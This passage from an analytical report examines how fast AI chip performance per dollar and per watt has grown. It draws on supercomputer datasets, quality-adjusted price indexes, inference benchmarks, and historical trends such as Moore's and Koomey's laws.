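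Newer data should help, because the series will soon include another transition between chip generations. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that Nvidia had recently begun shipping Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. In-house chips will complicate the series, though, because Google and Broadcom have started selling TPUs to outside customers, who presumably pay more than Google does. The same TPU could then appear to deliver less performance per dollar when an outside customer buys it.

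### Large AI supercomputers

For *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) collected data on about 500 AI supercomputers and fitted trends to 57 of them. Each of the 57 was among the ten fastest in the world in 16-bit arithmetic when it began operating, between January 2019 and March 2025.

| Quantity | Yearly growth factor | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | 2.54× | 2.35–2.74 |
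| Number of chips | 1.60× | 1.45–1.78 |
| Performance per chip | 1.60× | 1.49–1.71 |
| Hardware cost | 1.92× | 1.76–2.11 |
| Power | 1.95× | 1.77–2.15 |
| Performance per dollar | 1.36× | 1.29–1.42 |
| Performance per watt | 1.34× | 1.25–1.43 |

Dividing growth in performance by growth in cost gives 2.54 ÷ 1.92 = 1.32, or 32% a year. The direct estimate is slightly higher, at 36%. Missing cost data for some systems probably explains the difference.

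Performance per chip grew 60% a year, but efficiency grew more slowly because the chips also became more expensive and used more power. Total hardware cost grew by a factor of 1.92 a year, total power by 1.95, and the number of chips by 1.60, so cost per chip grew by a factor of 1.20 and power per chip by 1.22. Dividing 1.60, the growth factor for performance per chip, by these gives yearly growth of 33% in performance per dollar and 31% in performance per watt.

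The costs in this dataset are closer to list prices than the word "installed" suggests. Where a system's owner had not published a cost, Pilz and colleagues took the latest known price of its chips and multiplied it by 1.64 for the rest of the server, 1.23 for networking between servers, and 0.85 for an assumed 15% bulk discount. These multipliers are the same for every system and year, so they don't affect the growth rate among the estimated costs. The data show which chips the largest buyers installed and when, but not whether those buyers' discounts grew or shrank. Pilz and colleagues put the true cost of a system within a factor of about three of their estimate.

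Two of the systems show how much discounts can affect the estimated rate. Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, led in 2019 and cost about $200 million in 2025 dollars. Colossus, built by Elon Musk's company xAI, led in March 2025, with over 50 times Summit's performance at an estimated cost of $7 billion, or 35 times as much. Performance per dollar therefore rose by a factor of only about 1.5 in six years, or 7% a year. This is partly because Oak Ridge reportedly got its GPUs for close to half price, while the estimate for Colossus probably assumes ordinary prices with the standard 15% discount. The trend across 57 systems is much better evidence than this pair, but differences in discounts may distort it too, because government laboratories ran many of the leading systems in 2019 and companies ran most of them by 2025.

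The power figures have a similar limitation, because Pilz and colleagues estimated them for 85% of systems in the full dataset. They multiplied the chips' rated draw by a fixed 2.03 to cover other computing equipment, then added an allowance for cooling and electrical losses. That allowance fell from 22% of the computing equipment's power in 2019 to 10% in 2025, which improved efficiency by a little under 2% a year. Nearly all of the 34% yearly gain therefore came from more efficient chips.

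Performance per dollar grew more slowly here than in Epoch AI's sales data, partly because this dataset ends just as Blackwell was becoming common and so includes little of the jump that dominates the sales estimate. Part of the gap also comes from the number format. The estimate of 36% a year uses only 16-bit performance, and it rose to 51% when Pilz and colleagues used each system's highest speed in 32-bit, 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic. The dataset is also limited in coverage, with only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity and less than 4% of Google's TPUs.

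### Quality-adjusted price indexes

Economists who study computers have dealt with these problems for longer. They build quality-adjusted price indexes, which track a product's price after correcting for improvements in the product. Governments use these indexes to work out how much of a rise in spending comes from higher output and how much from higher prices.

The simplest kind of index is a matched-model index, which averages the price changes of individual products from one period to the next. Because each product is compared with itself, these changes don't reflect differences in quality. A new product enters the index only once it has prices for two periods. The method works for chips as long as sellers cut the prices of old models when better ones arrive.

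A matched-model index fails when chipmakers leave the prices of old chips unchanged. *Hedonic Price Indexes under Static Pricing* (Adams and Sawyer, 2024) gives an example from Intel's desktop processors. The i5-6400 went on sale in 2015 at $182. In early 2017 Intel introduced its replacement, the i5-7400, at the same price, with a base clock speed of 3.0 GHz instead of 2.7 GHz. Buyers got a faster chip for the same money, but a matched-model index would show no change because neither chip's price moved.

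In *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?*, Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017) argued that this had badly distorted the official US figures. Every Intel desktop processor introduced in 2000 and 2001 had a price cut within four quarters, compared with only about 20% of those introduced from 2010 to 2012. Over the same years, the Producer Price Index for microprocessors, a matched-model index from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, went from falling very quickly to hardly falling at all.

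They used a hedonic index instead. This method uses price differences between models to estimate what buyers pay for quality, and can therefore compare a new chip with an old one. For each pair of neighbouring years, they fitted

ln P = a + b ln S + dD

where P is a chip's price, S is its score on a standard set of programs called SPEC, and D is 0 in the first year and 1 in the second. The coefficient d is the change in log price for chips with the same score, so prices adjusted for quality change by e^d − 1. Byrne and colleagues used only prices from a chip's first year on sale. They suspected that Intel's later list prices either hid discounts or applied to chips that few people were still buying.

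| Index | 2000–2004 | 2004–2009 | 2009–2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPEC score, first-year prices (preferred) | −42% | −46% | −42% |
| SPEC score, all prices | −40% | −42% | −27% |
| Physical features, first-year prices | −41% | −18% | −14% |
| Official Producer Price Index | −48% | −26% | −6% |

The figures are average changes per year. The indexes agree fairly well up to 2004, while Intel was still cutting the prices of older chips, and then diverge.

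The quality measure matters as much as the choice between matched-model and hedonic methods. Clock speeds stopped rising after 2004 because faster chips produced too much heat, so Intel put several processor cores on each chip instead. Performance on SPEC's test of several tasks at once still rose 29% a year from 2004 to 2013. Byrne and colleagues concluded that regressions on features such as clock speed and number of cores had missed much of this improvement.

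### What a 42% fall means for computation per dollar

The same regressions give two growth rates for computation per dollar, depending on how the buyer spends. For someone who keeps buying chips of the same speed, the 42% yearly fall in price means a 72% yearly rise in computation per dollar (1 ÷ 0.58 = 1.72). Someone who keeps spending the same amount per chip gains much less, because price rose faster than speed from one chip to the next. Between 2009 and 2013, the coefficient b was about 2.6, which means that a chip with a 10% higher score sold for about 28% more. Dividing the yearly fall in log price by b gives growth in speed of about 23% a year for that buyer.

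AI forecasters usually want to know how many operations a budget will buy, which a hedonic index doesn't measure. If chips with twice the speed cost more than twice as much, buyers are paying extra to have that speed in a single chip. The index treats that premium as part of quality, while FLOP/s per dollar does not.

Another risk is counting the same improvement twice. In their 2023 paper on compute efficiency, Pilz and colleagues list a 42% yearly fall in the price of Intel's processors and a 29% yearly rise in performance as two trends that increase performance per dollar. But the 42% fall is already adjusted for performance, so multiplying the two would give growth of 122% a year, far more than either version of the calculation supports.

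### The dispute with official statistics

There is strong evidence that the official index understated the fall in prices. From 2009 to 2013, all of Byrne and colleagues' hedonic indexes, including those based on physical features, fell at least twice as fast as the official one. List prices for newly introduced chips also fell 11% a year from 2000 to 2013, before any adjustment for quality.

The 42% figure is less certain. The SPEC regressions explain only about 45% of the variation in log prices, compared with just over 70% for those using physical features. Buyers may pay for things that the score leaves out, such as built-in graphics. If those features changed from one year to the next, the regression would wrongly count their effect on price as inflation or deflation. The result also depends heavily on the coefficient for 2010 to 2011, which implies a price fall of 64% and accounts for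 nearly half of the total decline in log price from 2009 to 2013.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics responded by combining the two kinds of quality measure. Its *PPI Introduces Hedonic Price Estimation for Integrated Microcircuits Indexes* (2018) announced a hedonic adjustment for desktop processors. The regression always includes a score from the PassMark benchmark suite. Statisticians then add whichever physical features best predict the prices of chips held out of the regression.

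The first published result was a price rise of 0.7% in one quarter. Even with 81 price observations, the standard error was about 6 percentage points, so the result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 9% to a rise of about 11%. Adams and Sawyer later tested several hedonic methods on simulated data and found that the simplest did best with small samples. More flexible methods let the value of each feature change between periods, but their estimates varied too much from sample to sample.

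### What an index for AI chips would need

Small samples would be an even greater problem for AI accelerators. Byrne and colleagues had SPEC scores for 177 Intel models, while Epoch AI's sales-weighted estimate covers 24 chips from all manufacturers. Only a few important AI chips appear each year. A hedonic regression on so few chips could not reliably separate the value of arithmetic speed from that of memory capacity, memory bandwidth and fast links between chips, because these tend to improve together.

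The index would also need the prices buyers actually paid for each chip model in each quarter, and the number sold. Nvidia and its large customers keep most of this information private. In-house chips often have no market price, so the statistician would have to use either what the manufacturer charges Google or Amazon or an estimate of what an outside buyer would pay. Ideally, the index would judge quality by measured performance on AI models instead of peak speed.

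No statistical agency appears to publish such an index for AI accelerators. The US adjustment announced in 2018 applies only to desktop processors. Epoch AI's sales-weighted series is the closest substitute, but it measures quality only by peak speed and bit length, and it is affected by changes in the mix of chips.

A matched-model index would be a poor alternative. In Epoch AI's data, the H100's performance per dollar rose 25% between the first quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2025, partly because inflation lowered its real price. For chips that Epoch AI lists at the same price throughout, inflation is the only source of improvement. A matched-model index would therefore show growth of at most about 8% a year, over a period when the performance bought by the average dollar rose to two and a half times its initial level.

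## Rates measured by running AI workloads

Specification sheets and purchase records both rate a chip by its peak arithmetic speed, in FLOP/s. A company running a language model needs the chip to process tokens, the pieces of text (usually a little shorter than a word) that the model reads and writes. Tokens per second can grow faster or slower than peak FLOP/s. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the capacity of the world's AI chips to run agents (models that carry out long tasks in many steps) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their peak 8-bit speed grew 2.6-fold. On some simpler workloads, useful output has grown more slowly than peak speed.

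### When memory is the limit

A language model answers a request in two stages, called prefill and decode. During prefill, it processes all the tokens of the prompt together. During decode, it writes the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. Eric Schreiber of Aleph Alpha, a German AI company, explains that prefill speed depends largely on how fast the chip does arithmetic, while decode speed depends mostly on how fast it can fetch data from memory. To write even one token, the chip has to fetch the model's parameters, which are the numbers set during training. It applies each parameter it fetches to thousands of tokens during prefill, but to only one token per user during decode.

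Serving many users at once is more efficient because the chip fetches the parameters once for all of them. But the chip has to keep a cache of intermediate results for each user's conversation and reread it for every new token. These caches take up memory capacity and bandwidth.

Suppose a chip runs at 1,000 teraFLOP/s and has 200 GB of memory with a bandwidth of 4 terabytes per second. Its successor, two years later, has twice the arithmetic speed and the same memory capacity, but only 30% more bandwidth, or 5.2 terabytes per second. Both run a model with 100 billion parameters of one byte each, which fills 100 GB and needs about 200 billion FLOP per token. Each user has a conversation of 10,000 tokens with a 2 GB cache, so the remaining 100 GB has room for 50 users.

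In decode, the older chip reads all 200 GB in 50 milliseconds and generates one token for each user, or 1,000 tokens a second in total. The arithmetic takes 10 milliseconds and happens during the reading. The newer chip reads the same data in 38 milliseconds and generates 1,300 tokens a second. Its faster arithmetic doesn't help, because the older chip's arithmetic units were idle four fifths of the time. In prefill, arithmetic limits the speed. A 10,000-token prompt takes 2 × 10^15 FLOP, which the older chip completes in 2 seconds and the newer chip in 1.

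| Request | Chip time, older | Chip time, newer | Gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read 10,000 tokens | 2.00 s | 1.00 s | 2.00× | 41% |
| Read 10,000 tokens, write 1,000 | 3.00 s | 1.77 s | 1.70× | 30% |
| The same, with 95% of the prompt already cached | 1.10 s | 0.82 s | 1.34× | 16% |
| Write 1,000 tokens | 1.00 s | 0.77 s | 1.30× | 14% |

The third row is closest to the workload of an agent, which sends its whole history back to the model at every step. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) describes a set of recorded coding sessions in which over 95% of the input was already in the cache.

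Memory capacity also affects throughput. If the newer chip had 300 GB, it could serve 100 users and generate 1,730 tokens a second, because each fetch of the parameters would serve twice as many people. But each user would get only 17 tokens a second instead of 26.

Links between chips matter when a model is too large for one chip. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At 4 bits each, they fill 1,400 GB, or the memory of about five GB300 chips, and the chips have to exchange partial results for every token. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) models serving costs under limits on arithmetic, memory bandwidth, network bandwidth and delay. The cost model searches over batch sizes and ways of dividing the work between chips to find the highest speed a user can get at each cost per token.

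Memory used to improve about half as fast as arithmetic speed, a gap engineers call the memory wall. In its 2023 hardware study, Epoch AI found that memory capacity doubled every 4 years (19% a year) and bandwidth every 4.1 years (18% a year). In recent Nvidia chips, bandwidth has grown slightly faster than 16-bit arithmetic. It rose from 3.35 terabytes per second in the H100 in 2022 to 8 in the B300 in 2025, or 34% a year.

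Total bandwidth grows much faster than bandwidth per chip because the number of chips is also rising. Epoch AI multiplied each chip's bandwidth by its shipments and found that the total grew by a factor of 4.0 to 4.5 a year. That total covers only high-bandwidth memory, the separate memory modules used with GPUs and TPUs. As *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* points out, the total leaves out designs like Groq's LPU, which has its memory on the processor and can move 150 terabytes per second.

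### Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index

*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Jason Li, Epoch AI, November 2026) introduced an index that tries to account for these limits. Inference means running a trained model. The index estimates how many agent requests a chip can serve at once, given its arithmetic speed, memory capacity, memory bandwidth, links to other chips and support for short number formats. In the reference workload, each request has 262,000 tokens of context already in the cache and adds about 1,000 new tokens.

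Nvidia's GB300 scores about 25 times as high as the H100 on the index, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026), but has only 2.5 times the H100's 8-bit speed. The links between chips account for part of the difference. Nvidia sells nearly the same chip in racks that connect 72 GPUs and in servers that connect 8, and on the index, each GPU in the rack has about 1.9 times the capacity of one in the server.

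The GB300's advantage over the H200 is 8×. The two figures imply that the H200 has about three times the H100's capacity, although it has the same arithmetic speed and only 76% more memory. A small increase in memory can have a large effect when parameters fill most of it. For example, if each chip had to hold 60 GB of parameters, the H100's 80 GB would leave 20 GB for conversations and the H200's 141 GB would leave 81 GB, four times as much.

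Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* combines the index with sales data to estimate the agent capacity of all AI chips sold up to the second quarter of 2025 and up to the second quarter of 2026. A Russian news report on the work, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), gives a 90% range of 4.2 to 5.1 for the growth factor. The chips' total 8-bit speed grew 2.6×. Both growth factors include the increase in the number of chips, so their ratio is more informative. Agent capacity per unit of 8-bit speed rose by 77% (4.6 ÷ 2.6 = 1.77), in addition to any growth in 8-bit speed per dollar.

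Nearly all of that 77% probably comes from Nvidia's Blackwell generation. By mid-2026, Blackwell chips supplied 73% of agent capacity but only 50% of peak 8-bit speed. They therefore had 2.7 times as much agent capacity per unit of 8-bit speed as all other chips combined.

The index estimates what the hardware could do with good software. When Epoch AI compared it with measurements of Kimi K3 running on GB300s, the real throughput was about half the modelled figure. Comparisons between chips would still hold if every chip fell short by the same proportion, but the shortfall may differ. If the H200 reached 80% of its modelled throughput, the GB300's true advantage over it would be 5× instead of 8×.

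Epoch AI expects growth to slow. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agent capacity as those sold a year earlier, less than the 4.6-fold growth of the whole stock. If yearly additions kept growing 3.3-fold, the stock would grow about 3.6-fold in the next year and then settle towards 3.3. The next hardware transition also looks smaller. On the index, the VR200, a chip in Nvidia's Vera Rubin generation, scores 2.2 times as high as the GB300.

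### Benchmarks on real hardware

Benchmarks that run AI workloads on actual hardware don't require modeling it, but each has its own rules. MLPerf, run by the industry consortium MLCommons, sets models and accuracy targets, and companies submit results from their own systems. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, runs the InferenceX tests itself and publishes the settings. InferenceX includes fixed-length prompts and AgentX, which replays the timing and structure of recorded coding sessions. AA-AgentPerf, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, measures how many coding agents a system can serve while keeping each one fast enough.

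Any comparison has to include speed per user, because the same hardware's total output varies with it. According to Nexithon Technologies, MLCommons published results in November 2026 for a Vera Rubin system at two loads. With 1,536 requests at once, the system produced about 48,900 tokens a second, but each user got only 32, and one request in ten waited over nine seconds for its first token. With five requests, each user got 161 tokens a second, but total output fell by a factor of 61, to about 800.

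On short, fixed-length requests, the gains between generations are close to the gains in arithmetic or below them. SemiAnalysis compared the B300 with the H200 on the Kimi K2 models, which have a trillion parameters, using 8,000-token prompts and 1,000-token answers:

| Speed per user | B300, tokens/s per chip | H200, tokens/s per chip | Gain per chip | Gain per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 tokens/s | 2,181 | 867 | 2.5× | 36% |
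| 58 tokens/s | 1,575 | 700 | 2.3× | 22% |
| 75 tokens/s | 1,173 | 548 | 2.1× | 16% |

At the lowest speed, the price per million tokens falls from $0.39 to $0.29 with the B300. SemiAnalysis describes this as 36% cheaper per token, but it is a 26% fall in price, or about 36% more tokens per dollar. The chips reached buyers a little over a year apart, so these gains are no faster than the 30% to 41% a year that specification sheets suggest.

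The gain from Blackwell to Blackwell Ultra, the updated version sold as the B300 and GB300, is smaller still. Nvidia's *数据中心深度学习的推理性能* lists MLPerf results for three large text models. Each GB300 produced 19% to 28% more tokens per second than a GB200, although Blackwell Ultra's peak 4-bit speed is 50% higher. Connecting 72 GPUs instead of 8 also made little difference, with each GPU in the larger systems producing between 8% fewer and 10% more tokens. Epoch AI's index shows a 1.9-fold advantage for the larger systems. The advantage is probably smaller in these tests because they put much less pressure on memory than long agent sessions do.

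Agent benchmarks give far larger gains. In AA-AgentPerf, the agents' requests average about 27,000 tokens. At the easiest level, three quarters of requests must receive at least 30 tokens a second and 95% must start within ten seconds. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, Nvidia reports 57.5 agents per GB300 and 1.4 per H200, a ratio of 41. The ratio falls to 24 per megawatt because each GB300 drew about 1.7 times as much power as each H200.

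Here are the estimates of how much Blackwell Ultra improves on the H200:

| Measure | Workload | Per chip | Per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak 8-bit speed | None | 2.5× | – |
| InferenceX | Kimi K2 models, fixed length | 2.1–2.5× | – |
| Epoch AI's index (modelled) | Agents with 262,000 cached tokens | 8× | – |
| AA-AgentPerf | DeepSeek V4 Pro, agents | 41× | 24× |
| AgentX, reported by Nvidia | DeepSeek V4 Pro, agents | – | up to 15× |
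| AgentX, reported by Nvidia | Kimi K3, agents | – | up to 80× |

Model size probably explains much of the spread. An eight-GPU H200 server has about 1,130 GB of memory. At 4 bits per parameter, the Kimi K2 models would take up 500 GB and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800 GB, leaving much less room for conversations. Kimi K3 would not fit, so it would have to run across several servers with slower links between them. A company that wants to run Kimi K3 would get the 80-fold gain, but that figure is a poor guide to how much faster the GB300 runs a model that suits the H200.

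The result can reverse for very small models. According to guidance from Amazon's cloud division, cited by Nexithon Technologies, the H200 has 3.8 times the throughput of the L4, a small Nvidia chip, at 3.5 times the cost. The older H100 has 3.5 times the L4's throughput at 3.0 times the cost, so it provides about 7% more throughput than the H200 for the same cost.

### Software gains on unchanged chips

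Software can raise these scores as much as a new generation of chips does. IT-Online's *Blackwell Ultra delivers better performance, cost savings* (February 2026) relayed Nvidia's claim that four months of work on its inference software had made GB200s up to five times as fast on tasks needing quick responses. The gain was smaller at other settings. TechBriefly's *Nvidia reports 50x throughput gain for Blackwell Ultra in agentic AI push* (2026) cites SemiAnalysis data in which throughput per GPU had doubled at some speeds since October 2025. *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, from the venture capital firm Wing, reports the largest figure, with measured gains of up to 19× from software alone.

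Changes elsewhere in the system have similar effects. When the storage company WEKA and the cloud company Nebius gave a server with eight B300s shared storage for the caches of past conversations, output per GPU-hour rose by a factor of 3.7, mainly because the server no longer recomputed text it had already processed. WEKA sells such storage, so it had a reason to choose a workload that benefits from it, but the test used recorded coding sessions and ran for eight hours per configuration.

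MLPerf results can understate a hardware improvement when the chips run different software. On Qwen3-VL, a model that handles images as well as text, an eight-GPU B200 server running one software package scored 79, while a B300 server running another scored 78. When both chips ran the same package, a GB300 was 39% faster than a GB200.

Rerunning old chips with current software helps separate hardware gains from software gains, and InferenceX makes this possible. According to SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX*, tests run again whenever a configuration changes, such as after a software release, and earlier results stay in the database. Even with full data, the two gains can't always be separated cleanly. Suppose an old chip produces 100 tokens a second with old software and 150 with new software, while a new chip produces 200 with the old software and 600 with the new. The hardware gain is 2×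 with the old software and 4× with the new. Both figures are valid, and they differ because the new software uses features that the old chip lacks, such as 4-bit arithmetic or links to 71 other GPUs.

Benchmarks also influence the software they measure. Quilici and colleagues count more than 70 changes that developers made to public software packages using AgentX as a guide, and argue that most of these improvements carry over to real services. They may well be right, but growth in the AgentX score will still include gains from tuning for one kind of work, which developers can't repeat every year.

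### Manufacturers' claims per megawatt

The largest published gains are usually manufacturers' "up to" figures, which apply at one point on the curve between total output and speed per user. Nvidia's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* reports that, in Nvidia's own measurements, Vera Rubin racks produce up to 30 times as much per megawatt as GB300 racks on agent workloads. A more technical Nvidia post specifies that the 30-fold gain applies to DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX at 160 tokens a second per user.

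Epoch AI's estimate for the same step is 2.2× per chip, and the required speed probably explains most of the difference. Every system has a maximum speed per user, and as it approaches that limit it can serve only a few people at once. A comparison close to the older system's limit therefore divides by a number near zero. InferenceX has a milder example, also with DeepSeek V4 Pro. At 75 tokens a second per user, the B300 produced 3% less than the B200, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Inference Overview*. At 100, output fell from 255 to 117 tokens a second per chip on the B200 but only from 247 to 193 on the B300, which gave the B300 a 64% lead. (The two chips ran different software, so the lead is not purely a hardware gain.)

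A 30-fold gain is useful to someone selling very fast responses, who might otherwise need 30 times as much power. Most buyers could accept slower service on the older chips, so they would gain much less from upgrading.

AMD aims to raise the energy efficiency of a rack of AI chips 20-fold between 2024 and 2030, which requires growth of 65% a year. It has reported a fourfold gain so far, based partly on measurements and partly on modelling. Two years at the target rate would give a 2.7-fold gain, so a fourfold gain would put AMD ahead of schedule. But the modelled part is AMD's prediction about its own products, and it deserves less weight than a measurement that outsiders can repeat.

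### Using workload rates in forecasts

For a company planning next year's agent service, a benchmark of the model it plans to run, at the speed it needs, is better evidence than any trend in FLOP/s. The benchmark reflects the memory and communication limits the company will face, as well as the effect of current software, which the company wants to include.

These rates are less reliable for long-range forecasts. AgentX dates from August 2026 and Epoch AI's index from November 2026, and the agent comparisons above mostly reflect a single transition from Hopper, the generation of the H100 and H200, to Blackwell. MLPerf has existed for longer but replaces its models as they go out of date. If Epoch AI's two growth factors were extended for five years, capacity would grow about 2,060-fold at 4.6× a year and 119-fold at 2.6×, a 17-fold difference based on one year of data.

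A hardware rate taken from a benchmark also risks double counting, because it already includes some software progress that the algorithm factor in effective compute may count again. Epoch AI's index avoids most of this problem by modeling the hardware alone, but that also takes it further from measured output.

These rates also describe running models, whereas many forecasts are about training them. Training processes many tokens together, as prefill does, so it is more often limited by arithmetic speed. Applying the 77% rise in agent capacity per unit of 8-bit speed to training would probably overstate progress considerably.

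## The long record: Moore's Law and other trends in computing

Benchmarks of AI workloads cover only the last few years, and chip data sheets go back to about 2006. Records of transistor counts go back to 1959, energy efficiency to 1946 and the cost of calculation to 1850. These longer series span several technologies and at least two slowdowns, so they help show whether recent AI chips have improved unusually fast.

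### What Moore claimed

Moore's Law comes from *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965), which Gordon Moore wrote while running research at Fairchild Semiconductor, an early chipmaker. The article is about manufacturing cost, not speed. Putting more components (transistors, resistors and so on) on one chip spreads the cost of the silicon and packaging. But a larger circuit is more likely to contain a defect, so the maker has to discard a larger share. The cost per component is therefore lowest at some intermediate number of components. That number was about ten in 1962, according to Moore's *1995 SPIE Speech*, and 50 in 1965, according to the original article.

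Moore observed that the number of components per chip that minimized the cost per component had roughly doubled every year. He expected this to continue for at least ten years, reaching 65,000 components in 1975. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, he based the forecast on a line through five data points.

Even in this article, growth per chip differs from growth per dollar. Moore expected the chip with the lowest cost per component in 1970 to have 1,000 components, each costing a tenth as much as in 1965. Components per chip would grow 82% a year, but components per dollar would grow only 58%, because the chip would cost twice as much.

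Ten years later, Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, counted components on the most complex chips instead of the cheapest, and broke down their growth since 1959:

| Source of growth | Gain, 1959–1975 | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Larger chips | 20× | 21% |
| Finer lines | 32× | 24% |
| Better circuit and device design | about 100× | 33% |
| Total | about 65,000× | 100% |

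The design gains came mostly from wasting less space between components. Moore thought they could add at most another factor of four, so he predicted that growth would slow to a doubling every two years by about 1980. Larger chips and finer lines alone would have given a doubling every 1.7 years. *Implications of Historical Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computing* (Koomey, Berard and colleagues, 2011) reports an actual doubling time of about 1.8 years for microprocessors from 1971 to 2006.

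Many later authors give a doubling time of 18 months instead of two years. Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, attributes the 18-month figure to Moore's second forecast, but Moore wrote two years. Koomey and colleagues point out that Moore never made the popular claim that computing performance doubles every 18 months, although that rate fits personal computers well. Doubling every 18 months gives about 100-fold growth over a decade, while doubling every two years gives 32-fold growth.

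Intel, the company Moore co-founded, now defines the law in its *Press Kit* as a doubling of transistors every two years "with minimal rise in cost", which means the cost per transistor nearly halves with each doubling.

### Dennard scaling

More transistors do not automatically make a computer faster. The link came from Dennard scaling, which Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM described in 1974. The power a transistor uses when switching is roughly

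power = C × V² × f

where C is its capacitance (how much charge it takes to switch it), V is the voltage and f is the number of switches per second. Suppose engineers shrink every dimension by a factor of 1.4 and lower the voltage by the same factor. Capacitance falls by 1.4 and V² by 2, while the smaller transistor can switch 1.4 times as often. Each transistor then uses half as much power. Twice as many fit in the same area, so the chip's total power stays the same while it does 2.8 times as much work.

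This stopped working because the voltage could not keep falling. At very low voltages, too much current leaks through transistors that are supposed to be off. If engineers shrink the transistors without lowering the voltage, power per unit area rises by a factor of 1.4 at the old clock speed, and doubles if they also raise the clock speed by a factor of 1.4. The chip soon produces more heat than a cooling system can remove. Clock speeds therefore stalled, and chipmakers turned to multiple cores, which help only with work that a program can divide between them. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, date the end of Dennard scaling to around 2004.

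The energy needed for one operation is proportional to C × V², where C is capacitance and V is voltage. Each time transistors shrank, this energy used to fall by a factor of 2.8, but without a lower voltage it falls by a factor of only 1.4. With one shrink every two years, operations per joule would grow 68% a year with the voltage reductions and 19% without them.

### Koomey's law

The measured rates fall between those two figures. Koomey and colleagues divided the number of calculations each computer could do in an hour at full load by the electricity it used in that hour. From 1946 to 2009, the result grew 56% a year, doubling every 1.57 years, a trend now known as Koomey's law. The trend began well before the microchip, with efficiency growing 67% a year among the vacuum-tube computers of 1946 to 1958.

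The six-decade average hides a recent slowdown. In *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time*, Koomey reanalyzed the same data and found a doubling time of 2.6 years after 2000, or growth of 31% a year. Data from AMD for 2008 to 2016 lie almost exactly on the slower trend. Adding cores did not restore the old rate, according to *Calculating the Potential of Computing Efficiency*, an article on the website of the certification company DNV.

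These figures describe computers running at full load, but typical business servers ran at full load only 5% to 15% of the time. Koomey found that efficiency in typical use, which includes idling, improved faster than peak efficiency after 2008. This matters more for laptops than for AI chips, which their owners try to keep busy.

### Two centuries of computing costs

Koomey and colleagues took most of their performance data from the economist William Nordhaus, so the two series are not independent. Nordhaus collected data on 253 ways of computing, from pencil and paper to the personal computers of 2006. His unit of performance is the speed of a person who adds two five-digit numbers in 7 seconds and multiplies them in 80 seconds.

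No single test works for all these devices, so Nordhaus used several measures and linked them into one series. He rated the early devices by how fast they could add. For the first decades of electronic computers he used formulas that combine speed with features such as memory, and for recent machines he used benchmark programs such as SPEC. His cost figures include both capital and running costs. He assumed a real interest rate of 10%, depreciation of 10% a year and 2,000 hours of use a year, so the capital cost of a $1,000 computer is 10 cents an hour.

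Nordhaus reports log growth rates, which the last column converts to annual growth:

| Period | Log rate of cost decline | Yearly growth in computation per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| 1850–1945 | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 1945–1955 | 45% | 57% |
| 1955–1965 | 43% | 53% |
| 1965–1975 | 36% | 44% |
| 1975–1985 | 22% | 24% |
| 1985–1995 | 74% | 110% |
| 1995–2006 | 61% | 84% |

Computation per dollar rose about seven-trillion-fold, or 21% a year on average, but almost all of the growth came after the Second World War. A statistical test dated the change in growth rate to 1944. Nordhaus could not explain the slow period in the 1970s.

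The early data are poor. Nordhaus found information on 32 technologies from before 1940 but considered both the price and performance data reasonably reliable for only 12. Estimates of the same machine's performance differed by up to a factor of three. Even the abacus is hard to rate, because its speed depended on the user. In a 1946 contest in Tokyo, an abacus champion beat the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator. Nordhaus estimates that the champion was about 4.5 times as fast as hand calculation, while someone with the lowest grade of Japanese abacus licence was only about 10% faster.

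These errors are too small to explain the break, though. A threefold error spread over 95 years changes the annual growth rate by only about 1.2 percentage points. Nordhaus's other method, which compares typical machines from each period, gives pre-war growth of around 3% a year, far below the rate in every later decade.

The choice of benchmark matters more for recent decades. Nordhaus compared two sets of tests on the same 30 personal computers, and performance per dollar improved 27% a year on one and 46% on the other. From 1992 to 2002, performance per dollar grew 86% a year on his own index and 68% on a benchmark designed for personal computers. He also checked whether linking so many measures had distorted the long-run total. A computer timed on simple sums was 470 billion times as fast as a person, close to the index's 410 billion.

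The assumption of 2,000 hours a year is also a poor fit for modern data centres, where computers can run for all 8,760 hours. If use per machine has risen over time, the cost of computation has fallen faster than the series shows.

### General-purpose processors since 2000

Coyle and Hampton continued this work to 2022 by matching SPEC scores to the prices of general-purpose processors (CPUs). They give their rates as base-10 logarithms, so the paper's "19.5%" means growth of 57% a year. Converted to annual growth in performance per dollar, the results are:

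| SPEC test | 2000–2005 | 2005–2015 | 2015–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many tasks at once, whole numbers | 80% | 29% | 12% |
| Many tasks at once, fractional numbers | 82% | 27% | 10% |
| One task, whole numbers | 29% | 15% | 6% |
| One task, fractional numbers | 43% | 21% | −13% |
| Average | 57% | 23% | 3% |

The slowdown is clear, but the 3% figure depends heavily on the single-task test with fractional numbers, where performance per dollar fell. Without that test, the average is about 9% a year. Coyle and Hampton suggest that demand from AI and similar work may have raised the price of chips that do well on this test, and chip shortages after 2020 may have contributed.

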